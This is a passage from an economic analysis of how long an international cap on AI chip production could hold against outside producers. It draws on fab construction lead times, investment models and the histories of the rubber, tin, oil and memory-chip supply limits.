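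Other steps must happen in order. Engineers cannot install machines until the clean room, the dust-free hall where chips are made, is ready. They cannot increase production until the machines work, and they must make the chips before anyone can package them. A company with an established process and machines on order therefore needs three to five years for the fab, plus several months to package and install the chips. If it had to arrange a power supply from scratch, that could take longer than the fab.

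Spending more brings new capacity online only slightly sooner. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI. TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion that year, up from $40.9 billion in 2025 and $29.8 billion in 2024. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion there, but gave no firm schedule. Analysts expect TSMC to spend $75 billion or more in 2027. Most of that spending will not produce chips until about 2029 or later, although machines bought for finished buildings can start producing sooner. A cap would also affect how companies judge whether such investments will be profitable.

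### Capacity already under construction

TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Thirteen are in Taiwan, and some will package chips rather than make wafers. TSMC expects to open a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, its second Arizona fab a few months later, and two more 3-nanometre fabs, in Tainan and Japan, in 2028. It also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, in 2027.

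A cap that banned only new construction would let all the unfinished plants open. If they doubled chip output and it then stayed level, the stock of chips would eventually reach about six times its present size, rather than the three times calculated earlier for an immediate freeze.

The effect of a ban on new fabs therefore depends heavily on when it is signed. A ban signed a few years ago would have led to disputes over four or five unfinished TSMC buildings, and one signed today would lead to disputes over about 20. If governments negotiated for two years, most of the fabs TSMC has scheduled for 2027 and 2028 would be open before the talks ended.

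Governments could stop new capacity at a later stage than construction. In January 2026, the building for the second Arizona fab was complete but had no machines. The fab would have stayed empty if governments had stopped deliveries of chipmaking machines then, but it would have opened in 2027 as planned if they had exempted plants under construction.

An empty building would still let its owner start production sooner once the ban on deliveries ended. Reaching volume production would take about a year and a half, judging by TSMC's schedule for that fab, and much less if the machines were already inside. Governments could instead let the plants open and make other chips, which would preserve jobs and much of the investment, but the owners could later convert those lines to AI chips, as they convert lines now. A production quota avoids the dispute over which plants to exempt because it limits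 output from all of them, but it also leaves the unused capacity in place.

### How much time the lead times give a cap

The protection that a cap gets from construction times depends on what a rival producer already has when it decides to expand.

| Starting position | Time to volume production | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A working fab, a finished design, and access to memory and packaging | Months | Nvidia's H200 restart in 2026 |
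| A finished fab building without machines | About a year and a half | TSMC's second Arizona fab, from January 2026 (planned) |
| A site beside existing fabs | Under two years | TSMC's newest fab in Tainan (planned) |
| Manufacturing experience, but a new country | About four and a half years | TSMC's first Arizona fab |
| No process yet for the next generation of chips | Five to seven years | TSMC's estimate for its next generation |

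All five examples involve companies that can buy machines from ASML and the other leading toolmakers. A country that had to develop its own machines would need much longer.

The same cap can therefore delay one government by months and another by years. If Taiwan or the United States withdrew from a production quota, it would already have working fabs, although the United States might still need memory and packaging from abroad. A country with no advanced fabs would need several years to build them even if ASML agreed to supply it, and ASML has little spare capacity before 2029. This strengthens MIRI's case for controlling chipmaking machines as well as chips.

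These periods start when the rival begins to build, which may be well before the cap takes effect. A company that began a four-and-a-half-year project in January 2025 would reach volume production in mid-2029. A cap that started in January 2027 would hold against that company for only about two and a half years.

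## Why does a cap encourage the capacity that weakens it?

A company that opens a chip factory outside a cap can earn more than it would without the cap, because the cap raises the price of chips. A production quota holds the supply of chips below what buyers want at the old price, so buyers bid the price up. Each chip costs the same to make as before, and the seller gains an extra profit, called the scarcity rent. Some investors outside the quota then build factories that they would have rejected at the old price. Their chips arrive after a lead time, which is a few months for an owner of working factories and can be more than five years for a newcomer.

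A training threshold does less to encourage new capacity. MIRI's agreement would let factories keep selling chips, so the only scarce chips would be those that inspectors don't know about. This scarcity would reward smugglers and owners of hidden clusters but give investors little reason to build an ordinary fab.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accepts that such a regime would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and new national supply chains. But it argues that the present supply chain is unlikely to lose its dominance soon, because building it took decades and trillions of dollars. That is a good reason to expect outsiders to take a long time to catch up, but higher chip prices would make it easier for them to recover the cost of building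 a rival supply chain.

### How far the price rises

How much the price rises depends on how easily buyers can manage with fewer chips. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which for a small change is the percentage fall in the quantity bought divided by the percentage rise in price. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which models a market where computers can do AI work or cryptocurrency mining, uses this measure to work out how a price rise affects buyers' total spending. Spending falls if the elasticity is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

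If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, a 20% cut in supply multiplies the price by 0.8 to the power of −1/elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, this is 0.8⁻², or about 1.56.

| Elasticity | Price rise after a 20% cut in supply | Change in buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 205% | +144% |
| 0.5 | 56% | +25% |
| 1 | 25% | None |
| 2 | 12% | −11% |

Nobody has a good measurement of the price elasticity of demand for AI computing as a whole. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes it is between 0.2 and 0.7, because compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 from purchases of language-model services. But some of those customers were switching between companies that offered the same model, which would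 not help them if chips were scarce everywhere. The short-run elasticity for all AI computing is therefore probably below 1, in which case a 20% cut in supply would raise the price by more than 25%.

The elasticity for chips may be lower still, because chips are only part of the cost of an AI service. Robert Pindyck (1976), in *Gains to Producers from the Cartelization of Exhaustible Resources*, made the same adjustment for bauxite, or aluminium ore. Bauxite was about 8% of the cost of aluminium, so a short-run elasticity of 0.2 for aluminium became 0.016 for bauxite. If chips were half the cost of an AI service with an elasticity of 1, the elasticity for chips would be about 0.5, as long as operators couldn't do the same work with fewer chips.

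Given time, operators usually can. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) points out that buyers may respond differently to a lasting price change than to a brief one, and an outside investor has to plan for the lasting response. Substitutes also limit how far a price can rise. Pindyck calculated that manufacturers would switch from bauxite to clay if bauxite reached about $15.60 a ton. Gaming processors might limit the price of AI computing in the same way, although they are poor substitutes for AI chips.

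The pressure on prices would probably be greater than a single 20% cut implies, because demand for compute has been growing fast. If supply stayed fixed while the quantity buyers wanted at any price doubled, the price would double at an elasticity of 1 and quadruple at 0.5. The scarcity rent could then keep growing for years after the cap began.

### Who collects the rent

Suppose a chip sells for $10,000 before a cap, which covers its costs and an ordinary profit. If the cap raises the price by 56%, each chip earns an extra $5,600, known as a scarcity rent. A government could collect this money by taxing permitted chips or auctioning the right to make them, but buyers would still pay the high price, and an outside supplier that paid no tax would keep the whole $5,600. A legal maximum price wouldn't remove the incentive to supply outside chips either, because buyers who couldn't get permitted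 chips would pay more than the maximum for outside ones.

Outsiders often gain more from a supply limit than the producers who accept it, because they get the higher price without cutting their own sales. *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure*, a study of the oil market, shows that a disproportionate share of the extra profit goes to producers outside the cartel (a group of producers that agree to restrict output). In its model, the cartel is eventually the only supplier left, because oil is finite and the outsiders run out first. Chip factories have no comparable reserve to exhaust, so those enforcing a cap could not rely on outside suppliers running out.

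### When an outsider will build

An investor should build a plant if its expected profits over its whole life, discounted to the present, are greater than its cost. Discounting gives less weight to later profits, because the investor could have earned a return on the money elsewhere. If I is the cost today, r is the yearly discount rate and E[πₜ] is the expected profit in year t, the condition is:

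Σ E[πₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ > I

New capacity earns no profit until the lead time has passed. A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion, takes four years to build and then runs for ten. It earns $6 billion a year while the cap keeps prices high and $1 billion a year otherwise. The investor discounts future profits by 10% a year.

| What the investor expects | Present value of profits | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|
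| The cap lasts for the plant's whole life | $25.2 billion | Yes |
| The cap ends eight years after the decision | $15.0 billion | No |
| The cap ends just as the plant opens | $4.2 billion | No |
| The cap has a 6.3% chance of ending each year | $16.3 billion | No |
| The cap lasts, but a boycott reduces profits to $4.5 billion a year | $18.9 billion | No |

An investor will build the fab only if they expect the cap to last at least about eleven years from the decision to build. If construction took two years, about seven years would be enough. Long construction times therefore prevent some outside fabs from being built and delay the rest.

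Plan A's estimate for its own agreement implies a yearly risk of 6.3%, and at that risk a private investor would reject this fab. The danger is greatest around the opening date, when the investor has spent all the money and earned nothing. If a production quota ended then, permitted factories would restart their idle lines, and the new fab might open as the market filled with cheap chips. It could then earn even less than the $1 billion a year assumed here.

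A government may build anyway. It could persuade the investor in the fourth row to go ahead by offering a subsidy of about $4 billion, which is small compared with what the largest technology companies now spend on AI. A state that fears losing access to chips may also accept a much larger loss to secure its supply. It can buy all the output itself, and a foreign boycott would then do little to stop it.

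### Whether to wait

A chip factory has few other uses, so its owner can't recover most of the money if prices fall. That makes it valuable to wait for news before building. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year, forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building now has an expected gain of $300, which would ordinarily justify building. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected gain of $386, so the owner should wait.

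*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derives a general formula for the best time to invest when both costs and benefits are uncertain. Later calculations suggest that in many cases investors should wait until a project is worth at least twice its cost. A chipmaker outside the cap might likewise delay building a factory if governments were due to decide next year whether to renew the cap.

Long construction times can reverse this conclusion. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) modelled an electricity company that must expand to meet uncertain demand. Greater uncertainty made the company wait longer when a plant took one year to build. With a construction time of eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and the company sometimes built slightly earlier but chose a smaller plant. A company that waits for good news must then wait for the plant to be built,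 and it may miss the years when the plant would have been most useful. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) also finds that when construction is slow enough, investment first increases with uncertainty and then decreases.

Competition between outsiders may also encourage early building. Mason and Weeds (2005) show in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* that more uncertainty can speed up investment when there are two rivals and an advantage to being first.

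It is unclear which effect would be stronger for fabs. They usually take three to five years to build, which is between the two cases that Bar-Ilan and colleagues calculated, and a chipmaker has more freedom than an electricity company that must meet demand. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, add that investors can often change the pace of spending as news arrives. An outsider could prepare the site and put up the building, then order the expensive machines only if the cap seemed likely to last. Governments would then see new fab buildings early in a cap, before they knew whether the owners meant to finish them.

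In his 1990 paper, Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives or lower interest rates. This is a problem for governments that want a long cap, because convincing everyone that it will last for decades also convinces outside investors that high prices will last as long. Governments could make those prices less certain by keeping the right to raise the quota. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let them adjust quotas in response to factors such as demand and stockpiles. But every increase allows more of the computing power that the cap is supposed to limit.

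### What research on cartels adds

A production quota works much like a cartel's limit on output, except that governments behind a cap want the scarcity itself rather than the profit it brings. *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe* argues that a dominant producer with low costs and no capacity limit can drive outside producers from the market if it can commit to its future prices. Governments with a cap can't use this strategy, because they would have to flood the market with the chips they are trying to restrict.

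Pindyck's study of cartels shows how much a supply limit depends on buyers and outside producers reacting slowly. In his model of copper, a 10% price rise increases mine output outside the cartel by about 2% in the first year and 16% in the long run, and getting halfway to the long-run level takes between five and six years. In the oil model, the most profitable price for the cartel falls from $13 to $14 a barrel in the first year to about $10 after five years, as buyers and outside producers adjust. At a 10% discount rate, the cartel's profits are nearly six times what competing producers would earn in those first five years, but only about twice as high over the whole period.

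Whether restricting output is profitable also depends on market share. The bauxite cartel's members produced 74% of the ore outside the Communist countries, while the copper cartel's members produced only 32% of the copper. Pindyck concluded that restricting output would be profitable in bauxite but not in copper. If Taiwan joined a chip quota, TSMC's near-monopoly would put the quota in a much stronger starting position than the copper producers had.

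Cartels often last about as long as it takes to build new capacity in slow industries. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies and found a median life of five to six years, although many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. In the detailed case studies, new competitors were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of episodes, while cheating by members caused fewer than 10%. Entry accounts for a smaller share of breakdowns in broader statistical samples. Levenstein and Suslow also conclude that entry becomes more likely over time, as outsiders have more time to respond to high prices.

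These durations are only a rough guide to a cap on chips. The samples are not random, since many cartels are secret and prosecutors selected some of the cases. A cap would also have laws and inspectors to enforce it. Some cartels turned to governments to help keep outsiders away, for example through export taxes on potash or regulation of the salt trade. American salt producers' nineteenth-century cartels still collapsed within a year or two each, because new competitors could enter too easily. Controls on chipmaking machines could protect a chip quota better, since a new fab for leading AI chips needs machines that only ASML makes.

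### How chips differ from raw materials

Unlike a new copper mine, a new chip factory may open with an outdated product. If performance per chip kept growing about 1.6-fold a year and a newcomer took four and a half years to match today's chips, the leaders' chips would by then have about eight times the performance of the newcomer's. In an ordinary market, this lag deters newcomers more than the cost of the building does.

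A cap could weaken that protection if it stopped permitted chips from improving, because newcomers would then have a fixed target. Scarcity also makes older designs worth buying, as the high rents for H100s already suggest. A quota counted in chips would at least give permitted producers a strong reason to keep improving each chip, which would make it harder for outsiders to catch up.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, whereas much copper returns to the market as scrap. So an outside supplier must keep delivering chips to maintain its share of the stock. Governments that failed to stop an outside factory from opening could still reduce its effect by cutting off its machines, materials or customers.

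Service life also affects what buyers will pay. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates a chip's hourly cost by spreading its purchase price over the years its owner expects to use it, then adding electricity and maintenance. Doubling a chip's service life from three years to six halves the purchase cost per hour. Buyers who expected a long cap could plan to use each chip for longer, so they would pay more for it. They would pay little extra if they expected the cap to end next year, because cheap new chips would soon make theirs less valuable. The price outsiders receive could therefore fall well before the cap ended.

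Chipmaking costs also fall steeply as a producer gains experience, whereas mines tend to become more expensive as the best ore runs out. Even TSMC needs one to two years to bring a new fab to full production, partly because its engineers learn to reduce defects by running the line. A newcomer's first chips would be few and expensive, which makes entry less attractive, but it could apply what it learned to its second factory. A temporary cap on chips could leave behind a permanent competitor with much lower costs than it had when it started.

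### How lead times and buyers change the result

An invented model separates the effect of the lead time from the effect of buyers. The permitted stock of computing power is 100 units. Factories add 20 units a year and 20 retire, so the stock stays the same. Outsiders deliver their first 2 units in year 5, and their yearly output then doubles. Their chips also last five years.

The outside stock is 2 units in year 5, 6 in year 6, 14 in year 7 and 62 by year 9. The table shows when it would pass a tenth and then half of the permitted stock if the first delivery came earlier or if buyers' refusal slowed the growth of outside production.

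| First outside delivery | Yearly growth in outside output | Outside stock passes 10 | Outside stock passes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 100% | Year 7 | Year 9 |
| Year 2 | 100% | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Year 5 | 20% | Year 8 | Year 16 |
| Year 2 | 20% | Year 5 | Year 13 |

Doubling every year is an extreme assumption. By year 9 outsiders would be delivering 32 units a year, more than all the permitted factories together, which would require enough machines, memory and customers. With growth of 50% a year, the outside stock would pass 10 in year 8 and 50 in year 11.

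The model also assumes that demand keeps growing. If the cap had cut supply by 20%, from 125 units to 100, and demand then stood still, outsiders could bring the price back to its old level by adding 25 units, and the scarcity rent would disappear. After that, only outsiders with costs low enough to compete without the cap, or states willing to accept losses, would have reason to expand further.

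Lengthening the lead time by three years postpones each stage of the erosion by three years but doesn't slow it once deliveries begin, whereas a boycott by buyers does. The outside stock takes two years to grow from a tenth to half of the permitted stock when output doubles every year, and eight years when output grows by 20% a year. If governments could tolerate leakage of only a tenth, the longer lead time would help them more than the boycott. If they could tolerate up to half, the boycott would help more, even if outsiders started delivering in year 2.

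## What happened when producers limited rubber, tin, oil and memory chips?

In all four industries, producers not bound by the limits gained market share while the limits were in force or soon after they ended. Much of their early supply came from projects that were under way before prices peaked. By then, growers in the Dutch East Indies had rubber trees, a Brazilian company was mining tin, oil companies had found oil in Alaska and the North Sea, and Korean firms were selling memory chips. Projects that investors started because of the high prices took longer, and in rubber they began producing only after the limit had ended.

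### Rubber, 1922 to 1928

Rubber growers expected a boom after the First World War, but tyre makers improved their methods and demand slumped. British producers persuaded their government to restrict exports, as Wueschner recounts in *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926*. The restrictions, known as the Stevenson scheme, applied to growers in Malaya and Ceylon. Officials estimated how much each estate could produce and let it export a percentage of that amount. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, the scheme was built around a London price of 15 pence a pound, and exports above the permitted amount faced a duty that rose to prohibitive rates. Plantations could produce a pound for about 10 pence, by an estimate in Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates.

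The Dutch government refused to join the scheme. British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, agreed to follow it voluntarily, but they grew only 25% to 30% of the rubber there. The other growers could export as much as they liked.

Rubber prices began to rise sharply in the last three months of 1924. They went from 18 pence a pound in January 1925 to 56 pence in June, and were at 56 pence again in December. The limit was only part of the reason. Manufacturers were also switching to low-pressure tyres, which then needed about two pounds more rubber each, so demand for rubber grew even though demand for tyres did not. At 56 pence, a grower with costs of 10 pence made 46 pence on every pound, compared with 5 pence at the price the scheme was based on.

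Growers outside the scheme could respond at once by taking more rubber from their existing trees. In July 1925 the British colonial secretary, Leo Amery, told Parliament that both the producing area and the output of the Dutch East Indies had increased, especially on land owned by local people. He also said that exports from the British territories were lower in 1924 than in 1922 (Hansard, 1925). The extra Dutch rubber arrived within three years of the start of the scheme and must have come from older trees, because growers had planted almost nothing between 1920 and 1922.

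New planting increased after the price rose. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* reports that smallholders planted a very large amount of rubber in 1925, 1926 and 1927, especially in the Dutch East Indies. Some of this planting only replaced trees that the owners had damaged by tapping them too hard. Rubber trees take about five to seven years to mature, so those planted in 1925 could not produce until about 1930.

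For most of 1926, the British government let rubber estates export their full rated output. It said it would restrict exports again if the average price fell below 21 pence, up from the original trigger of 15. Restrictions returned, and the government removed them for good in November 1928. The scheme had lasted six years, and the planting it encouraged added to world supply in the 1930s.

When a member of Parliament asked whether the scheme was helping Dutch growers expand at British expense, Amery conceded that it must benefit everyone outside it, but he saw no reason to think British interests would suffer in the long run, according to Hansard. Most of the new trees had not yet matured when he spoke, so export figures could not yet have shown how much capacity the scheme had created.

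### Tin, 1956 to 1985

The International Tin Agreements were a series of five-year pacts between producing and consuming countries, starting in 1956. Their two main tools were export controls and a buffer stock of tin, according to *Operation Of The International Tin Agreement* (Witzig, 1981). The manager of the buffer stock was supposed to keep the market price between the minimum and maximum set by the agreements, by buying tin when prices were low and selling it when they were high.

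The price of tin rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82, according to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*. US consumer prices roughly doubled in those years, but the real price of tin still about doubled. The high price encouraged producers outside the agreement, above all in Brazil.

Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had cut their tin output to support a price of about $12,000 a ton, which also benefited Brazil. Brazil's largest tin company, Paranapanema, had begun work in the Amazon in 1969 and commercial production in 1971, when the country still imported tin from Bolivia. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Producer Says Tin Prices Should Fall* reported that by the time of the crisis, the company produced 70% of Brazil's tin and its president was calling for free trade and lower prices.

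The tin agreement lost leading members while outside supply was growing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Bolivia, all leading members of the fifth agreement, did not sign the sixth, according to The Northern Miner's *Tin price shows steady strength after cartel’s collapse*. The sixth agreement also took over only 27,666 of the 49,385 tonnes in the old buffer stock, which SUNS (1987) says limited its ability to support prices.

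The manager borrowed money to keep buying tin and hold the price up. On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council, which ran the agreement, announced that it could not pay its debts. It defaulted on almost £900 million, and tin fell from about £8,900 to £5,500 a tonne. The collapse came about 13 years after the steep price rise began and 14 years after Paranapanema's first commercial output.

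A buffer stock made the agreement especially vulnerable to producers outside it. When Brazil added tin that no user wanted at the minimum price, the Council had to buy it, so the Council was paying to support the producers who were undermining it. Falling demand made this worse. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*, published five years after the crash, quotes a US State Department mining expert who said that demand had fallen for ten years while production rose.

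Tin producers tried again after 1985 with their own export limits. Brazil and China, two of the world's largest producers, did not take part, and Thoburn concludes in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that their sales did much to make the limits ineffective. This second attempt had no buffer stock or debts, so those cannot explain why it failed to control supply.

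### Oil, from 1973 to shale

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of oil-producing states founded in 1960. In 1973 its members raised the official oil price, which they used to calculate oil companies' taxes, from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel. Arab members also refused to sell to the United States and some other countries for five months, but this reduced OPEC's output by only about 4%. OPEC didn't give its members formal production quotas until 1982, after prices had peaked.

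After prices rose in 1973, companies could profit from oil that was expensive to extract. They had already found Alaska's largest field in 1968 and the first big British field in the North Sea in 1970. British North Sea production started in 1975 and the Alaskan pipeline opened in 1977, two and four years after the price rise. A company that began exploring in 1973 would have needed longer to start production.

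OPEC's output fell from about 31 million barrels a day in 1979 to about 16 million in 1985. Over the same period, world output fell by about 9 million barrels a day as consumers used less oil, while producers outside OPEC raised their output by about 6 million. OPEC therefore lost more output to falling demand than to other producers.

Saudi Arabia accepted much of the loss in sales, cutting its own production to support the price until 1985. It then increased output to win back customers, and oil fell from around $30 a barrel in November 1985 to little more than $10 within months. The price support had depended heavily on Saudi Arabia's willingness to keep losing sales, and it ended about 12 years after the first big price rise.

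Other members were much less disciplined. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Its nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day. Changes in the quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in those countries' output.

A quota might still reduce output if OPEC expected cheating and set it low to compensate. The Council on Foreign Relations says Colgan accepts this objection. Colgan therefore also compared how quickly 42 oil-producing states used up their reserves between 1980 and 2010. After allowing for factors such as investment risk, war and the size of reserves, Colgan found no reliable sign that OPEC members produced more slowly than other countries. Saudi Arabia may be the exception, as it seems to restrict its output for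 its own reasons. In the Watson Institute's *OPEC at 60* (2020), Colgan says that OPEC sets easy targets and often fails to meet them.

If that is right, OPEC is weak evidence about how long a strict quota lasts, because it may rarely have had one. It is better evidence about enforcement, because it suggests that governments can sign quotas and meet regularly for decades yet still produce about what they would have anyway.

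Shale oil later repeated part of the earlier pattern. US companies learned to extract oil from rock that had been too costly to exploit, and US crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 9 million in 2015. Carnegie Endowment (2015) expected shale and independent producers to keep reducing OPEC's importance. OPEC responded by joining other producers in a larger group, OPEC+. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, a production cut by OPEC+ in late 2022 had no obvious effect on prices, which had fallen to around $75 a barrel by May 2023. Prices might have fallen further without the cut.

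### Memory chips, 1986 to 1991

The closest precedent for a chip quota is an agreement on memory chips between the United States and Japan. It mainly covered dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds data while a computer is working. In 1986 Japanese companies made 67% of the world's 64-kilobit DRAM chips, 82% of the next generation, which held 256 kilobits, and 99% of the one after that, which held one megabit.

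US producers accused Japanese chipmakers of dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below a fair price. In the agreement of September 1986, Japanese companies accepted minimum prices set by the US Commerce Department. Japan's government was also to monitor export prices, but the text was vague about whether the government had to stop cheap sales in other countries. The agreement did not limit output. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, explains that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could raise prices only by getting companies to sell less. MITI told companies to reduce production, including a 10% cut in February 1987.

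MITI could delay export licences but had no legal power to enforce the cuts, and companies at first evaded the cuts easily. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip was worth about $50,000 a trip. In Hong Kong, the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into deals below the minimum price, and US officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators.

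In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. Chip companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and by November the US government considered Japan to be complying with the rules on dumping. The limit worked only after 14 months and US tariffs, even though a handful of companies made most of the chips.

The price of a memory chip normally falls sharply after the chip is introduced, but the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm, 1993) reports that prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988. Analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on 1M chips that year.

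Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to a surge in computer sales and to MITI's cuts, which had also reduced investment in new factories. Flamm thinks any combination of miscalculation by producers, government guidance and deliberate collusion could explain the shortage. *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* puts more weight on the agreement itself, arguing that its price floor forced companies to reduce capacity and turned the market into a cartel.

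The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but their prices didn't soar in 1988. US companies had never stopped making EPROMs, and Japan's share of the market was much smaller. This suggests that a limit on some producers raises prices only when those producers control most of the supply.

Government guidance also helped Japanese chipmakers limit production. In September 1981 NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu each announced a freeze on increases in 64K production, but the effort failed when two Japanese rivals expanded later that year. After several years of MITI guidance, the companies were better at limiting output. In 1989 they cut it again to keep prices up, although Japan's government had formally given up production controls. Someone who had attended private meetings told Flamm that managers there had printouts of each company's output and capacity.

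### Did the agreement create the Korean chip industry?

Irwin writes that higher world prices accelerated the entry of the Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Higher prices seem to have sped up Korean entry rather than started it, because Korean firms were already in the market. The table shows their share of world production, from Flamm's data.

| Year | 64K chips | 256K chips | 1M chips |
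|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1986 | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 1987 | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 1988 | 37% | 7% | 11% |
| 1989 | 45% | 10% | 15% |

The 64K figures exaggerate the Korean advance because the largest Japanese companies were abandoning that chip for newer ones. The other two columns are more informative. Flamm estimates that a new plant took 12 to 18 months to become operational and another 6 to 12 months to work properly. A factory that a Korean company ordered on the day of the agreement would have reached mass production between early 1988 and early 1989, so Korea's rise from 2% to 9% in 256K chips during 1987 must have come mostly from earlier investments.

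The agreement may have contributed more to the growth in 1M chips in 1988 and 1989. Higher prices also gave Korean firms more money to invest in the next generation of chips. But they would probably have become important competitors without the agreement, perhaps a few years later. By 1992 they were strong enough for Micron, a US memory maker, to accuse them of dumping.

High prices did not bring every potential producer into the market. In June 1989 six US companies, including Intel and Hewlett-Packard, each put up $50,000 towards U.S. Memories, a planned joint DRAM manufacturer. It collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and large buyers such as Apple would not promise to buy its chips. Prices had been weakening for about a year, so investors could not count on them being high when a plant opened.

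The price floors ended in 1991. US computer makers, who had paid higher prices because of the shortage, organised against the floors in 1989 and reached a compromise with US chipmakers in 1990. The limit therefore lasted about five years, and domestic buyers did more to end it than Korean competition did.

### How long outside supply took to matter

The timing in the four cases depends on whether one counts from the start of the limit or from the rise in price. The table gives both figures where they differ.

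| Good | Price rise | Main outside suppliers | Time until their supply mattered | How the limit ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber | From 18 to 56 pence a pound in five months of 1925 | Growers in the Dutch East Indies | Up to 3 years from the start of the limit for existing trees, at least 8 for new ones | Britain removed it in 1928 |
| Tin | From $3,700 to $16,700 a ton, 1972 to 1981–82 | Brazil, later also China | About 10 to 13 years from the start of the price rise | Default in 1985 |
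| Oil | Official price from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel in 1973 | Alaska, the North Sea and others | 2 to 4 years for first deliveries, about 12 for the price collapse | Saudi Arabia raised output in 1985–86 |
| Memory chips | From $2.20 to $3.50 for a 256K chip, 1986 to 1988 | Korean companies | 1 to 3 years from the agreement | The US and Japan dropped the price floors in 1991 |

The shortest times all involve suppliers who had a head start, so construction times predict the second wave of outside supply better than the first.

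Outside supply made the limits harder to keep, but none ended for that reason alone. The tin manager then ran out of credit, Saudi Arabia lost patience, and computer makers organised. The date at which outside capacity becomes significant is better understood as the start of a period when the limit could fail than as the date when it does.

### What larger samples show

Four cases are too few to establish a typical lifetime. Levenstein and Suslow compared nine samples of between 23 and 1,348 cartels each, and the average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The 42 international cartels in their own sample, which US or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, lasted about 5.4 years on average. That average combines two rather different groups, since many of the cartels lasted only one year and about twice as many lasted between four and six.

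Estimates of how long cartels last depend on what researchers count. In a sample of 71 international cartels from between the world wars, those that ended on their own lasted 3.7 years on average. Including those stopped by the Second World War raises the average to 8.3 years. Cartels also often broke down and formed again, and it isn't obvious whether to count this as one long cartel or two short ones.

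More recent work gives similar lifetimes. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* found that 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022 lasted four years on average. About a fifth survived for less than three months, while the longest lasted around twenty years. Police and prosecutors end many private cartels, but they do not threaten an international chip quota. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) used a statistical model to separate "death by antitrust" from other causes, such as entry and disagreement. It found that cartels which had to punish members for cheating were unstable, so frequent penalties under a chip quota would be a sign of instability as well as a deterrent.

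The sample most like a government cap contains 40 legal Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported. They lasted 10 years on average, longer than the cartels in any other sample. Levenstein and Suslow left out cartels that states run themselves, such as OPEC, because governments have aims other than profit and other ways to enforce their decisions. Their figures therefore give only indirect evidence about a treaty between governments.

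If the risk of ending were the same every year, cartels that last an average of 5 years would have a yearly risk of about 18%, and those that last an average of 10 years would have a risk of about 10%. Plan A assumes a yearly risk of 6.3%, which would make its agreement more durable than even the state-backed Japanese cartels.

Higher prices do not always shorten a cartel's life. In one of the older samples, cartels that could raise their price to 200% above the cost of production and distribution lasted 8 years on average, while the others lasted 2.7. Control over most of the supply probably explains both the high prices and the long life. A chip quota that raised prices a lot would attract more entrants, but the price rise would also be a sign that outsiders could not yet supply much.

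Research on commodity agreements, which governments run, is more pessimistic. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* reviews more than a century of these agreements and finds that they had a poor record of stabilising prices, although many left behind useful industry associations. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a large share of production.

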